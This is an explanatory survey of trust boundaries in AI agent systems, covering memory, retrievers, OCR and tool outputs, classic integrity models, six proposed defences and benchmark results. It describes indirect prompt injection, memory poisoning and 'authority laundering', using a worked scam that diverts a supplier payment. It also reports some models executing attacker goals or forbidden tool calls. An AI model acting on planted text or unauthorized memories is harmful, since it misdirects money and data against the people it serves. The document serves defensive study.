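# Trust boundaries in AI agent systems: memory, retrievers, OCR and tool outputs as partially untrusted components

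## Agents, trusted components and integrity: the background

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop by an ordinary computer program, called the host. On each pass, the host sends text to the model and the model produces more text. If that output contains a request for a tool, such as a web search, a database query or a bank transfer, the host runs the tool and adds the result to the text for the next pass. Many agents also have a memory, a database of notes that persists across conversations. The user writes only a small part of the text the model receives. The rest comes from emails, web pages, scanned documents, other programs, and notes the agent saved in earlier conversations.

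Security engineers use the term trust boundary for a point where data passes between components that they trust to different degrees. An agent has several. Microsoft's documentation for its Agent Framework, a software kit for building agents, lists the model service, the stored chat history, the services that supply memories and retrieved documents, and whatever the tools connect to. To judge whether an agent is safe, you need to know which of these components it depends on, and for what. For example, a database may return exactly the bytes that someone stored in it, although nobody checked whether they were true. Such a component is partially untrusted, meaning that it should be relied on for some named properties but not for others. Most of the vocabulary for this comes from work on shared military computers in the 1970s.

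### One turn of an agent with memory

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, give the loop a compact notation. At time *t* the agent has a task *Q*, an observation *o* (the latest message or tool result) and a memory *M*. A retrieval function *R* picks out the part of memory that suits the task, and the model, written π, produces an action *a*:

*m*ₜ = *R*(*M*ₜ, *o*ₜ, *Q*)

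*a*ₜ = π(*o*ₜ, *m*ₜ, *Q*)

The action can be a message to the user, a tool call or a change to the memory. Afterwards, the system may update its memory by extracting whatever looks useful for later from tool results and reasoning, merging the new notes with the old ones, resolving conflicts and discarding some notes. The database therefore often stores a short, rewritten version of the original material.

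Suppose a document arrives on Monday. The host passes it to the model, which condenses it into a two-line note, and the host stores the note. On Friday the user asks for something related. The retriever compares the request with the stored notes, usually by a similarity score, and returns the closest few. The host pastes them into the prompt next to the user's request, and the model answers, perhaps with a tool call. *Memlineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026), a proposed defence for agent memory, classifies tools as sensitive if they write files, move money, send data out over the web or run code. If Friday's tool call is one of these, a document that the user may never have seen has helped cause a payment or a deletion. The similarity score measured only how relevant the note was to the request, not whether its source was entitled to justify the action.

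### Instructions and data in one stream

A running system puts the task and the retrieved memory, which the notation above writes as separate arguments, into one prompt as neighbouring paragraphs. The language model takes this prompt as a single sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words) and computes its continuation from all of them together.

The host can mark where each part begins. Chat models use roles for this, and Microsoft assigns each role a level of trust. System messages, which the developer writes, rank highest, while user messages, the model's earlier replies and tool results all count as untrusted. The marks help, and developers train models to give system messages more weight, but the marks are themselves part of the sequence. Databases have a stronger safeguard, because a programmer can send a query with blanks and supply the values separately, and the database will then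 never run a value as a command. Prompts have no equivalent guarantee, so the model may follow a sentence in a retrieved note that reads like an order. Text can also have the wrong role. Microsoft warns that add-ons that supply memory can insert messages under any role, including system, and that an attacker who tampers with a saved session could move text into a more trusted role.

Indirect prompt injection exploits this. An attacker puts text where an agent will later read it, and the text changes what the agent does. The attack is "indirect" because the attacker never talks to the agent. Ouyang and Hou include web pages, documents, external tool outputs and messages from other agents among the possible places for such text. Memory makes the problem worse because a planted note can stay in the database for many sessions until a matching request retrieves it.

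A false statement of fact in the planted text is often enough on its own, and it is harder to spot than an instruction because it looks like ordinary business data.

### The reference monitor and the trusted computing base

In 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and it had to assume that some of them would write hostile programs. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported an expert panel's work on the problem and proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do.

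Anderson set three requirements for the monitor. It must be tamper-proof, because an attacker who can alter the check doesn't need to bypass it. The system must always invoke it, and any program allowed to skip the check becomes part of the security machinery and must meet the same standards. It must also be small enough to analyse and test completely, since otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

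Anderson showed how a commercial machine of the day failed to meet these demanding conditions. The Honeywell 635 had hardware that confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but most of its operating system ran with that check suspended. The operating system could not serve as the monitor either, because it and its supporting software contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse. A language model would do worse, because the text it reads can change its behaviour, which is close to what "tamper-proof" rules out, and nobody can exhaustively check a network with billions of parameters. A model may still be useful for spotting suspicious content, but these weaknesses are a good reason to leave the final decision on a payment to ordinary program code.

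Nibaldi (1979), in *Specification of a Trusted Computing Base (TCB)*, used the term for all the access control mechanisms in an operating system, and treated the TCB as an implementation of Anderson's monitor. In the broader sense that suits agents, the TCB is the set of components whose failure or compromise can break a stated security guarantee. "Trusted" here means that the guarantee depends on these components, not that they are reliable. Engineers want the set to be small because, as Nibaldi argued, once it is proven to work, the rest of the system does not need to be verified. Which components belong to the set depends on the guarantee. For "No money goes to an account that finance has not approved", the TCB might be a register of accounts, a few hundred lines of code and the machine they run on. Ouyang and Hou, for their guarantee, assume an intact host program and secret signing keys.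 For "Every summary is accurate", the TCB would include the model.

Two more of Anderson's points apply to agents. Teams that try to break into a system can find flaws, but if they fail, the state of its security remains unknown. The monitor also assumes that the system can always identify the user it is dealing with, which Anderson treated as a separate problem. Identifying the user is much of the difficulty with agents, because one prompt can mix text from an employee, a supplier and a stranger.

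### Biba's integrity rule

Early work on military computers dealt mostly with secrecy. K. J. Biba's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (MITRE, 1977) addressed the improper modification of data. In Biba's definition, a subsystem has integrity if people can trust it to follow a well-defined code of behaviour, whatever the merits of that code. An attacker can damage integrity directly, by overwriting a protected file, or indirectly, by supplying bad data that a legitimate program then uses. Biba compared the direct attack to an assault with a knife and the indirect one to poisoning someone's food. To guard against indirect attacks, a system must be able to determine, at each access, where the information originally came from and what path it took.

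Biba's best-known answer, the strict integrity rule, gives every running program and every piece of data an integrity level. A program may read only data at its own level or higher, and may modify only data at its own level or lower. If a program passes information from item 1 to item 2, the program's level is therefore no higher than item 1's, and item 2's level is no higher than the program's. The same holds at every later step, so information can never reach an item with a higher level than the one it came from.

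Under this rule an agent entitled to make payments could not open an email from outside. The same MITRE report offers a looser scheme, the low-water mark, in which a program may read anything but drops to the level of the lowest thing it has read. A variant applies the same idea to data. For agents a simple order of three levels is enough to work with:

untrusted < agent-written < trusted

Untrusted text comes from outside, as emails and web pages do. Trusted data is what an entitled person or system entered. Agent-written text is what the model composed from trusted material; it ranks lower because models make mistakes. Combined data takes the lowest level among its inputs:

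level(output) = min(level(input 1), …, level(input *n*))

When the model combines inputs, "agent-written" counts as one of the input labels. A summary of two trusted records is therefore agent-written, and a summary of a trusted record and an outside email is untrusted, however well the model wrote it. Ouyang and Hou use a finer four-level scale, with two levels for derived text.

The weakness of the scheme is that levels can only fall. MITRE called the behaviour of the low-water mark "rather disagreeable" because a program could cut itself off from files it needed and recover only by starting again. In the variant for data, careless use leaves everything at the lowest level. An agent that reads the company's mail every morning would quickly bring about that state. The data variant also only makes bad modifications visible afterwards, rather than preventing them. Practical designs therefore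 need a deliberate way to raise levels and a rule about who may do so.

The report also describes the ring policy, which restricts what a program may modify but lets it read anything and makes it responsible for validating what it reads. An agent that relies only on its model to validate what it reads is in much the same position.

### The confused deputy

Integrity levels describe data but don't specify whose permission a program is using when it acts. A program can act with the wrong permission even when no program involved is malicious. The standard example, which Hardy called a nearly true story in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), happened at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

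Tymshare kept a compiler in a system directory. The company's engineers gave the compiler permission to write to that directory so that it could record statistics about its use in a file there. The directory also held the billing records. Users who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user who had learned the name of the billing file entered it. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write to the directory, and the billing records were lost.

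The obvious repairs do not work well. The compiler could refuse file names in the system directory, but some users might have a legitimate reason to write there. It could refuse the name of the billing file, but other files were sensitive too, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The code that wrote the debugging output had been correct until the engineers added the licence.

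Hardy concluded that the compiler held authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the licence, and could not keep them apart. It should have used only the user's authority when writing debugging output, but it had no way to specify this. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy came to prefer capabilities, which are references that identify a file and carry permission to write to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user with no right to the billing file would have no capability for that file to pass on.

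An agent is easily confused in the same way. Its permission to use the payment tool comes from the company, while the details of the payment may come from anyone whose text reached the prompt. Separating the two is harder than it was at Tymshare, where the compiler wrote its statistics and debugging output at different points in its code, so a programmer could attach the right authority to each. A model produces the whole tool call at once from all the text in its prompt.

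### The supplier's account number

Suppose a company has an accounts assistant, an agent that pays its bills. Only the company's finance staff can edit its register of suppliers, which lists one supplier's bank account as ending in 4471. Last month, someone emailed in the supplier's name to say that its account now ends in 9028, and attached a scanned invoice with the same number. The assistant processed the email and saved a note that the supplier's account ends in 9028. The supplier has not changed banks, and the new account belongs to the sender.

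Today an employee asks the assistant to pay the supplier's outstanding invoice.

| Component | Its job | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Memory database | Return what it stored | Returns the note unchanged |
| Retriever | Rank notes by their fit to the request | Puts the note about this supplier's account first |
| Email tool | Deliver messages as received | Delivers the email |
| OCR (software that turns images into text) | Transcribe the invoice | Reads 9028, correctly |
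| Language model | Turn the request and the available text into a tool call | Fills in 9028, the newest number and the most frequent one |
| Payment tool | Pay the account in the call | Pays 9028 |

Every component worked as intended, but the money still went to a thief. Improving the components would not help, because more accurate OCR would only read 9028 more reliably. The email also contained no hidden command, so a filter that looks for injected instructions might find nothing to remove.

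A careful model might well have checked the register, noticed 4471 and asked the employee about the difference. But if the company relies on the model to do this every time, it has made the model part of the trusted computing base for its payments.

The agreement among the three sources is very weak evidence because they all trace back to one sender. The invoice was attached to the email, and the assistant based its note on the email. Under the lowest-level rule, the note is untrusted like the email, even though the assistant wrote it. The employee authorized a payment to the supplier but did not mention 9028. As at Tymshare, the permission and the target came from different parties.

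Suppliers do sometimes change banks, though. An honest supplier could have sent the same email, and then 9028 would be right and the register out of date. The two cases can't be told apart from the text, so someone entitled to change the register has to confirm the new number through a channel that the sender of the email does not control.

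## Which components an agent has to trust

To stop the payment to 9028, the company could add code that compares the account in every payment call with the register of suppliers. It would then depend on that code, the register and the people who can edit the register, instead of relying on the model to notice the mismatch. Anyone who secures an agent makes a similar trade, and six systems published in 2026 come with fairly exact descriptions of what they depend on.

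### Six published trusted computing bases

*Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) describes a control layer between agents and an ordinary operating system, with criteria for judging the architecture but no measurements. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes a system in which permissions can only shrink each time one agent delegates work to another. The system also refuses certain combinations of actions, such as reading a confidential document and then emailing an outsider, even where it would allow each action alone. *CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) would require signed evidence for every external effect, traceable to an original grant of permission.

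Two of the designs concern memory. MemLineage, a defence by Ouyang and Hou, signs each memory entry and records which earlier entries it came from. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) keeps unapproved memory text out of the main model's prompt. The last design, the HCP (Handle Capability Protocol) runtime, runs tools for an agent. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (Liu, 2026) defines a grant as a record of who may do what to which resource. The runtime checks each call against a list of these grants, and a user's approval cannot replace a missing one.

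| Design | Inside the trusted base | Outside it | Place of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Operating Systems | Policy engine, permission checks, the layer that all tool calls pass through, sandbox controls, audit system | Retrieval models, summarizers, classifiers | Outside |
| Bounded Agents | Identity provider, policy decision and enforcement points, signed policy, approval service, audit store, keys | Retrieved text, users' documents, tool outputs, messages from other agents | Outside, and possibly under an attacker's control |
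| CONTINUITY | Issuers of grants and provenance records, verifier, keys, record of used permits, the points where actions take effect | Memory, gateway and adapter stages | Outside, and assumed hostile |
| MemLineage | Host program, signing keys, log anchor, model weights and inference | Web pages, third-party documents, messages from other agents; tool outputs are "semi-trusted" | Inside, in the sense that nobody has tampered with it |
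| PerMIT | The code around the model, the channel for typed input, origin labels, stored entries, the approval display and the approver | Tool outputs, pasted text, summaries, the model that searches memory | Outside, and free to follow any strategy |
| HCP runtime | Host, identity settings, approval channel, policy engine, grant store, data store, audit log, tool adapters | Tool descriptions, content that services return | Outside, and free to request any operation |

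All six designs include the code that decides on an action and the code that enforces the decision in the trusted computing base. They differ most on whether to include tool adapters and the model.

A shorter list of trusted components does not make a design safer, because the designs guarantee different things. PerMIT guarantees that the user typed or approved, for that tool, every value in a sensitive tool call, so the employee would see 9028 on the screen before the payment. Under HCP, the call must match a current grant, which helps only if the grant names the account. Muruaga's Bounded Agents leaves other mechanisms to check individual parameters, so a company that relied on it alone could still pay 9028, because its assistant has a legitimate reason to use the payment tool.

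The trusted base can also be larger in operation than in the diagram. Sharma and Shah put classifiers outside it, but they accept that some policies will need one, for example to decide what kind of data a file holds. The policy engine then enforces the classifier's answer even if it is wrong. If the guarantee is "no customer data leaves the company", a wrong answer breaks it, so the classifier belongs to the trusted base for that guarantee.

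### What a compromise of each component would break

The next table assumes a gate, written in ordinary code, that checks each sensitive call independently of the model. Without this gate, nearly every case in the table would end in an unauthorized action.

| Component | What an attacker who controls it could do |
|---|---|
| Policy engine | Have forbidden actions approved, so that every later check passes |
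| Action gate | Run tool calls with no check, which makes labels, grants and signatures useless |
| Keys | Sign false grants or false memory entries, within the role of the stolen key |
| Origin labeller | Bring outside text in as trusted text |
| Audit log | Hide or invent past actions; stop all work, if the gate refuses to act without a record |
| User approval channel | Show the user one action and obtain approval for another |
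| Tool adapter | Carry out an action other than the approved one |
| Memory database | Delete or withhold notes; alter notes and their labels too, unless signatures expose the change |
| Retriever | Choose which notes the model sees, and so steer its answers and proposals |
| OCR | Give the model false text, and cause a false payment if the gate accepts that text as evidence |
| Summarizer | Write false notes, and launder outside text if its summaries get a higher label than their sources |
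| Model | Propose any call, misuse permissions it already has, and mislead the user |

Liu tested some of these dependencies by removing checks from copies of the HCP runtime, one at a time, and rerunning 18 attacks and 25 legitimate tasks. The complete runtime blocked all the attacks and finished all the tasks. Six attacks succeeded when the runtime no longer compared calls with grants. Removing the audit log let none through, because the log supplies evidence but doesn't block calls. Liu warns that a check may still be useful even if none of the attacks succeed without it. Removing the check on which resource a call would actually touch also let none of the 18 attacks through, but a targeted test then produced an unauthorized read.

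The damage a stolen key can do depends greatly on which key it is. In CONTINUITY, a thief with the key that issues original grants can authorize almost anything, and later checks will accept those grants as valid. A thief with the key for one processing stage can impersonate that stage, but cannot start a new chain of permission or sign for another stage. The stricter the rules for that stage, the less the thief can do.

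A valid signature is also weak evidence that a change was legitimate. In Zheng and Yang's example, a policy gateway approves a payment to "merchant 9". An adapter must turn this alias into a bank account, and a compromised adapter substitutes the attacker's account and signs the result. The tool is still the permitted payment tool, and a permit issued afterwards matches the attacker's account. CONTINUITY prevents this by requiring a separate, trusted directory to sign the link between alias and account.

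Zheng and Yang tested 2,560 attacks, using 20 variants of each of 32 kinds of fault in four areas of work. The full system allowed no harmful effects. A version with a policy gateway and a permit for the exact final action, but no check on what happened between the two, allowed harmful effects in 65.6% of attacks. The researchers designed the faults themselves and ran no language model, so the results show that the checks meet their specification but don't measure how often real attackers would succeed.

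### "Partially untrusted" as a list of properties

Few of these components are either wholly reliable or wholly useless. The term "partially untrusted" becomes exact once it refers to a guarantee *G* and a list of properties *P*₁ to *P*ₙ. A component is partially untrusted for *G* if *G* holds whenever the component has the listed properties and the rest of the base works, whatever else the component does:

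*P*₁ and … and *P*ₙ and (the rest of the base works) ⇒ *G*

The list can be empty. If the gate reads the register of suppliers directly, then "no money goes to an account that finance has not approved" requires nothing at all from the retriever. An agent that is to do useful work and keep its origin labels in order needs more:

| Component | Relied on for | Not relied on for |
|---|---|---|
| Memory database | Returning the stored bytes, with the label and source recorded at the time | Truth of the note; permission to act on it |
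| Retriever | Returning entries that exist in the database, each with its own label | Finding every relevant entry; ranking true entries above false ones; permission to act |
| OCR | Returning text for the image it received, with a link to that image | Correct characters; truth of the document; the sender's authority |
| Tool output | Coming from the named tool, in reply to this call | Truth of the contents; authority of any instruction in them; honesty of whoever wrote the text the tool fetched |

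A property in the middle column may be an assumption or something the host checks. Ouyang and Hou assume that retrieval returns authentic entries, and they exclude attacks on the retriever's ranking from their study. In PerMIT, by Jiang and colleagues, the model that searches untrusted memory must cite the entries it used, and ordinary code confirms that each one exists. If any does not, the search counts as having found nothing. The model therefore cannot invent an entry, but it can still pick a misleading one.

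Liu counts tool adapters as fully trusted, and argues that the label "partially trusted" would "obscure the assumption on which enforcement depends". An adapter turns a general request into a specific operation on a service. The HCP runtime depends on each adapter to declare which permissions it needs, what effects it has and which resource it will really touch. Adapters also run in the same process as the runtime, so a malicious one could call internal functions or change shared data.

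The objection holds whenever nothing confines the component to its list. The definition above requires *G* to hold whatever else the component does, and an HCP adapter can do anything the runtime can do. Describing the adapter as "relied on only for accurate declarations" would therefore assume good behavior that nothing enforces. A retriever that runs as a separate service and can only return text is different, because the worst it can do is return bad text.

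Isolation alone doesn't fully answer Liu. Suppose the payment adapter runs in its own sandbox, the gate approves a payment to account 4471, and the adapter pays account 9028. The host relied on only a few properties of the adapter, but one of them was that it pays the account the gate approved, and that failure was enough to lose the money. The word "partially" describes how many properties the host relies on, not how much depends on each.

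### Whether the model belongs in the base

Ouyang and Hou assume that nobody has altered the model's weights or diverted its work to a compromised server. They need this assumption because MemLineage traces each note to its sources, and a model with a planted backdoor could produce a harmful note from its weights alone. The records would then show only clean sources.

The other designers do not count the model among the trusted components. Sharma and Shah treat its output as a proposal that takes effect only if it passes deterministic checks. Zheng and Yang assume that it will propose whatever suits the attacker. PerMIT, by Jiang and colleagues, uses one model to choose actions and a second, isolated model to search untrusted memory without access to tools. They prove that their guarantees hold whatever either model does, even if the attacker controls the one that searches memory.

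This disagreement is partly only apparent. Ouyang and Hou assume that the model's weights are intact, which is a much weaker assumption than that the model resists planted text. Their design exists because a model with intact weights can still turn a malicious web page into a harmless-looking note. The disagreement over backdoors is real and comes from the guarantees each design offers. PerMIT controls the exact values that reach a sensitive tool, regardless of why the model chose them.

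PerMIT's guarantee is also narrow. An approval covers only a value for a named tool, not the task, the time or the other values in the same call, so a hostile model could repeat a payment whose details the user had already approved. Zheng and Yang also accept that a hostile model can give bad advice or write harmful text. A designer can leave the model out of the trusted base if the goal is to keep unapproved values from reaching the payment tool, but nobody has found a way to do so if the goal is for the assistant to do what the employee wanted.

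Muruaga tested a defence that assumes the model is compromised, using AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates email, banking, travel and messaging. The test inserted the attacker's tool call immediately after the agent's first legitimate one, so the model had no chance to refuse. Attempts to send data or money out succeeded in 75% to 100% of cases without the defence and in none with it. The defence reduced the success rate of destructive actions from 38.6% to 4.0%, and of manipulation, such as false calendar entries, from 90.5% to 12.1%.

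Of the 609 attacks, 18 still succeeded. Fourteen of these used the same type of action as the user's own task, so a check on action types could not distinguish the attack from the task. The defense also lowered the share of user tasks completed. In runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6, that share fell by 8.6 percentage points when the test simulated a person approving the calls that needed approval, and by 13.9 points when the system refused those calls.

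### Rules that developers train into models

Developers also try to make the model treat instructions differently from data. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, ranks OpenAI's own rules first, then instructions from the developer who built the application, then the user's. Since February 2025, the spec has given tool outputs, file attachments and quoted text no authority by default. The model should treat any instruction in such text as information about the text, unless someone with authority tells it, outside that text, to follow what the text says.

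Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, has a similar rule. Claude can take instructions from Anthropic, the businesses that deploy it and its users, but not from documents, search results or tool outputs. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should take note of them without obeying them. The constitution treats reliability as a separate matter, so Claude may believe a well-established programming tool more readily than a poor website, but it should not take instructions from either.

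A successful indirect prompt injection breaks such a rule, so attack tests measure how reliably models follow it. Muruaga cites results from two benchmarks. In the Gray Swan IPI Arena, which covered 272,000 attacks, attacks succeeded against all 13 frontier models, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. On TRAP, the rates for six frontier models ranged from 13% to 43%. The gap suggests that the rate depends heavily on the attacks and the set-up, and that no single figure describes how vulnerable a model is.

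Newer models can do much better on a given test. Liu ran live models on 24 AgentDojo tasks with planted text. GPT-6.1 Sol encountered the planted text in 141 of 144 sessions and never attempted the attacker's action. When the text presented the attacker's goal as an unfinished step of the user's task, DeepSeek V4 Pro carried it out in 4 of 17 sessions without external checks. It also attempted the goal with the checks on, but they blocked every attempt.

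GPT-6.1 Sol's clean record is good evidence of how it handles those texts, which Liu had fixed in advance, but weaker evidence of how it would handle an attacker who adapts. Ouyang and Hou found that framing mattered a lot for an older model, GPT-5.3 Codex. It obeyed none of the planted notes when the user's question was unrelated to them. It carried out the attack in one of six banking tests under the standard set-up, and in all six after the researchers made the tool outputs more persuasive.

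A trained rule is only a tendency in the model's weights, so there is no separate step that an engineer could inspect or prove correct. Testers can only sample the model's behaviour, so Anderson's caution about failed break-in attempts applies too. An enforced rule is a branch in a program that the call must pass through. Muruaga similarly notes that a model may ignore the instruction "always ask before deleting" in its prompt but cannot skip it if a gateway applies it. Attackers can also keep trying, and at the lowest attack success rate in the Gray Swan results, 0.5%, a thousand attempts would produce about five successes.

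Training still matters because a gate that can block a payment can't detect when a summary of the morning's mail is subtly slanted in the sender's favor. Training also reduces the number of bad proposals, which leaves people with fewer refusals to sort out.

However, neither developer's rule would have prevented the company's loss, because the email about the new account gave the model no instruction. A model that followed either rule perfectly would treat 9028 as information and might then use it.

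### Where the trust goes

When a designer removes a component from the trusted base, the agent has to trust something else for what that component used to guarantee. If the host signs every memory entry, the database can no longer alter one unnoticed, but this now depends on the signing keys and on the code that chose the label before the host signed it. CONTINUITY doesn't need an honest adapter because it uses a directory of aliases, but a wrong entry in that directory would lead to a wrong payment with evidence that shows no errors.

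CONTINUITY allows a payment to use an outside value, such as the amount on an invoice, only if a trusted validator has signed a release for that value. Zheng and Yang note that their system does not prove that the validator read the invoice correctly. If the validator uses OCR, the OCR must also be trusted, although it is not on their list of trusted components.

PerMIT treats everything its searching model writes as untrusted until someone approves the exact text. This shifts trust to the screen that displays the text and the person who reads it. Jiang and colleagues also allow a language model to approve the text, which makes a model a trusted component again at the point where a single wrong answer does the most harm. Their proofs don't cover how accurate that model is.

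Muruaga's design uses no origin labels because it treats all text as data that can never authorize anything. An agent using it has to trust the people who sort tools into types of action and write the list of forbidden combinations. Four of the 18 successful attacks worked because that list did not forbid reading something and then deleting it.

The other designs with running code depend heavily on trusting whatever assigns the origin labels. Jiang and colleagues assume that each label reflects the true source. Liu relies on adapters to declare what kind of data they handle. Zheng and Yang need the surrounding program to record all text given to the model, and their prototype cannot check that it did. If the program leaves out a web page, the signed record is authentic but incomplete. Ouyang and Hou's design has to infer which earlier entries influenced a new one. One of their methods uses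 a second language model for this, and under the default settings an attacker can get a clean label by making that model report no influence.

The labeller is still a sensible place to put the trust, as long as it labels data by channel and not by content. A rule such as "everything from the email tool is untrusted" takes a few lines of code that never have to read the email. That comes close to Anderson's requirement that the trusted part be small enough to test completely. But the labeller's mistakes are hard to notice, because every later component works as designed with the wrong label. If an administrator sets up an import from the shared mailbox as a trusted source, the database will store 9028 as trusted, signatures will protect it, and the gate will let it pass.

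Even a faultless labeller records only the last channel through which text arrived. PerMIT labels text that the user types as trusted and text that the user pastes as untrusted. If an employee reads 9028 in the supplier's email and types it into the request, it gets the highest trust label, and the payment will go through without anyone being asked to approve it.

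## Why a relevant memory gives no permission to act

The accounts assistant found its note about account 9028 because the note concerned the right supplier. That was a good reason to read the note, but not to pay 9028. There are three separate questions about a memory: whether it is relevant to the task, whether it is true, and whether its source may justify the action.

### Relevance, truth and authority

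The supplier's account shows how the answers can differ. The last column covers authority, the set of uses that an item's source is entitled to justify.

| Memory | Task | Relevant? | True? | May its source justify the action? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note of 9028, from a thief's email | Pay the supplier | Yes | No | No |
| Note of 9028, from the email of a supplier that really has changed banks | Pay the supplier | Yes | Yes | No |
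| Register entry of 4471, after a change of bank that finance has not yet entered | Pay the supplier | Yes | No | Yes |
| Finance's rule that payments above $10,000 need two signatures | Pay an invoice for $200 | No | Yes | Yes |

Correct information does not give the assistant permission to act on it. The honest supplier's email contains the right number, but only finance staff may change where the company sends its money. An authorized instruction can still be wrong. If the assistant pays 4471 after the supplier has left that bank, the payment fails, but the assistant has followed finance's instructions, and finance can correct the register.

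Relevance does not even guarantee a correct answer. *Relevance Is Not Sufficiency* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) borrows a distinction from the law of evidence, where a single item can be relevant but only the whole record can be sufficient. In one example, a user asks how many days a remote shutter release for a camera took to arrive. The memory system retrieved the 5 February order and other notes about photography but missed the 10 February arrival, and the agent answered with something about selling an old tripod.

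*EvoMemState* (2026) describes a case in which the agent has every record it needs. The user used to like hiking, has since changed preferences and must avoid strenuous activity. The agent may still suggest a mountain hike if it has not worked out which record should take priority now.

A robot's memory of an earlier failure can resemble the present situation and still be out of date, concern another object or contradict the current sensor readings. *CoreSense* (Li, 2026) therefore adds a separate gate after retrieval that "never converts similarity alone into permission". Li tested the system with and without the gate, using the same recalled episodes. Without it, the system wrongly chose to proceed in 20% of the abnormal cases in a cable-handling test and 40% of those in a test based on recordings of real robots. With it, the system never did. However, the gate relied on ready-made labels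 in these tests. When a vision model judged the raw video instead, the gate still let nothing unsafe through, but it also blocked every normal case.

### Authority as a set of permitted uses

Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, give the distinction an exact form. They study consolidation, the step in which an agent turns conversations and observations into short lasting memories. Take a conversation history *H* and a claim *p* that occurs in it. The sources of *p* determine its authority label, ℓ\*(*p*, *H*), and Π(ℓ) is the set of uses that a label ℓ permits. Let *m* be the memory that the agent stores, and Π̂(*m*) the set of uses that its stored form implies. A false upgrade occurs when

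Π̂(*m*) ⊈ Π(ℓ\*(*p*, *H*))

In words, the stored form implies at least one use that the source did not permit.

There are three labels. "Authorized" memories can support facts about the user and the user's preferences, decisions and instructions. "Attested" memories record what a trusted source reported, but do not show what the user wants. "Unendorsed" memories may serve as background, but cannot justify a protected action unless the user approves.

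Zhan and colleagues give the example of a calendar tool, which can show that a time slot is free but not that the user wants to book it. If consolidation turns "the calendar shows a free hour on Friday" into "the user plans a meeting on Friday", the new sentence implies booking, which is outside the tool's set of uses. Sources therefore can't be ranked by a single authority score. The calendar may well be more reliable than the user about which hours are free, but it has no authority over how the user spends them.

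Authority collapse occurs when consolidation keeps a claim but loses the limits its source placed on its use. In the accounts assistant's note, for example, "an email gives the account as 9028" became "the supplier's account ends in 9028". This can happen even when the claim is true and there is no attacker. Zhan and colleagues call it authority laundering when an attacker exploits the collapse.

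Suppose one history permits the agent to act and another does not, but both leave the same memory *m*. The agent's action is π(*o*, *m*, *Q*), where *o* is the observation and *Q* is the task. If *o* and *Q* are also the same, even a better model cannot tell the two histories apart, because its inputs are identical.

### How often consolidation loses the limits

To measure this, Zhan and colleagues built a benchmark, AuthMem-Bench, from 50 customer-service conversations with airlines, shops and telecom companies. They turned each conversation into seven pairs of histories, 350 pairs in all. Both histories in a pair contain the same claim and lead to the same later task, but the claim comes from a different source in each.

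In one pair of histories, a user asks about the rules for cancelling a reservation. In the authorized history, the user also mentions that their home city is Asterhaven, an invented place. In the unauthorized history, the user never mentions it, but the airline's lookup tool returns a third-party report with the same claim. An agent could store "The user's home city is Asterhaven" in either case. The later task requires the user's home city but does not supply it, so the agent has to take it from memory. The tool call that is correct after the authorized history is forbidden after the unauthorized one. Other pairs test whether the agent treats an assistant's suggestion as the user's decision, or an outside procedure as a standing rule.

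The researchers ran seven consolidators on seven language models. They adapted five from the instructions of existing memory products and wrote the other two themselves. False upgrades occurred in 48 of the 49 combinations. The exception, a version of the product Mem0 running on GPT-5.5, stored none of the 350 unauthorized claims, so it had nothing to upgrade.

Forgetting hides much of the problem elsewhere too. On average, the consolidators dropped the unauthorized claim in 74.0% of cases, upgraded it in 17.8%, and kept it with its limits in only 8.2%. When they kept such a claim, they lost its limits about two-thirds of the time. They also forgot 38.5% of the claims the user made directly, so the omissions are poor evidence of caution.

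Zhan and colleagues then marked the claim and told the models to store it. Upgrades rose from 21.6% to 55.8%. When they also told the models to preserve who had made each claim and whether the user had agreed, upgrades fell to 9.9%, and the models still stored nearly as many claims. The benefit varied widely between models. With this instruction, Gemini 3.1 Pro upgraded 0.6% of the unauthorized claims and GPT-5.4 mini upgraded 29.7%.

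These rates apply to the consolidators' instructions, not the complete products. One set of instructions told the model to leave out source information. A language model judged whether each stored memory counted as an upgrade.

### What models do with the stored claim

In a separate test, the researchers skipped consolidation and gave each of the seven models a ready-made memory along with the later task. They scored only exact tool calls and didn't use a language model as a judge. The unauthorized-action rate is the share of unauthorized cases in which the model made the forbidden call, and task success is the share of authorized cases in which it made the required call.

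| What the model received | Unauthorized actions | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| The claim without its source | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| The claim without its source, and a warning that memory may be unreliable | 26.2% | 26.1% |
| The claim with its source named in the text | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| The claim without its source, and the correct label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| The claim with its source, and the correct label | 2.7% | 53.9% |
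| The most restrictive label on every memory | 5.1% | 5.1% |

When the text does not name a source, the model receives the same input in both halves of a pair, so the two rates had to be almost equal. The experiment's new finding is that the models acted about half the time when given only a plain sentence, and never without it.

Naming the source in the text gives models the missing information, so this comparison tests how well they use it. Task success was only 13 percentage points above the unauthorized-action rate, which means that models often acted on a claim even though the text said it came from a third party. When the claim didn't name its source but had the correct label, the gap was 48 points. Some of that improvement may come from a short explanation of what each label permits, which models received with the labels but not with the plain text.

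Giving every memory the most restrictive label, to test whether caution alone would be enough, blocked most unauthorized actions but also about as large a share of legitimate ones. MITRE's low-water mark had the same weakness, because one untrusted input could lower the trust level of everything that came after it.

The labels in this test were only text in a prompt, which a model could ignore. GPT-5.4 mini made the forbidden call in 33.1% of cases even though the source-free claim was correctly labeled, while the other six models did so in 0.6% to 1.7%. An action gate could block such a call from any model if the gate could trace the detail to the memory that supplied it.

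### Labels that the system assigns itself

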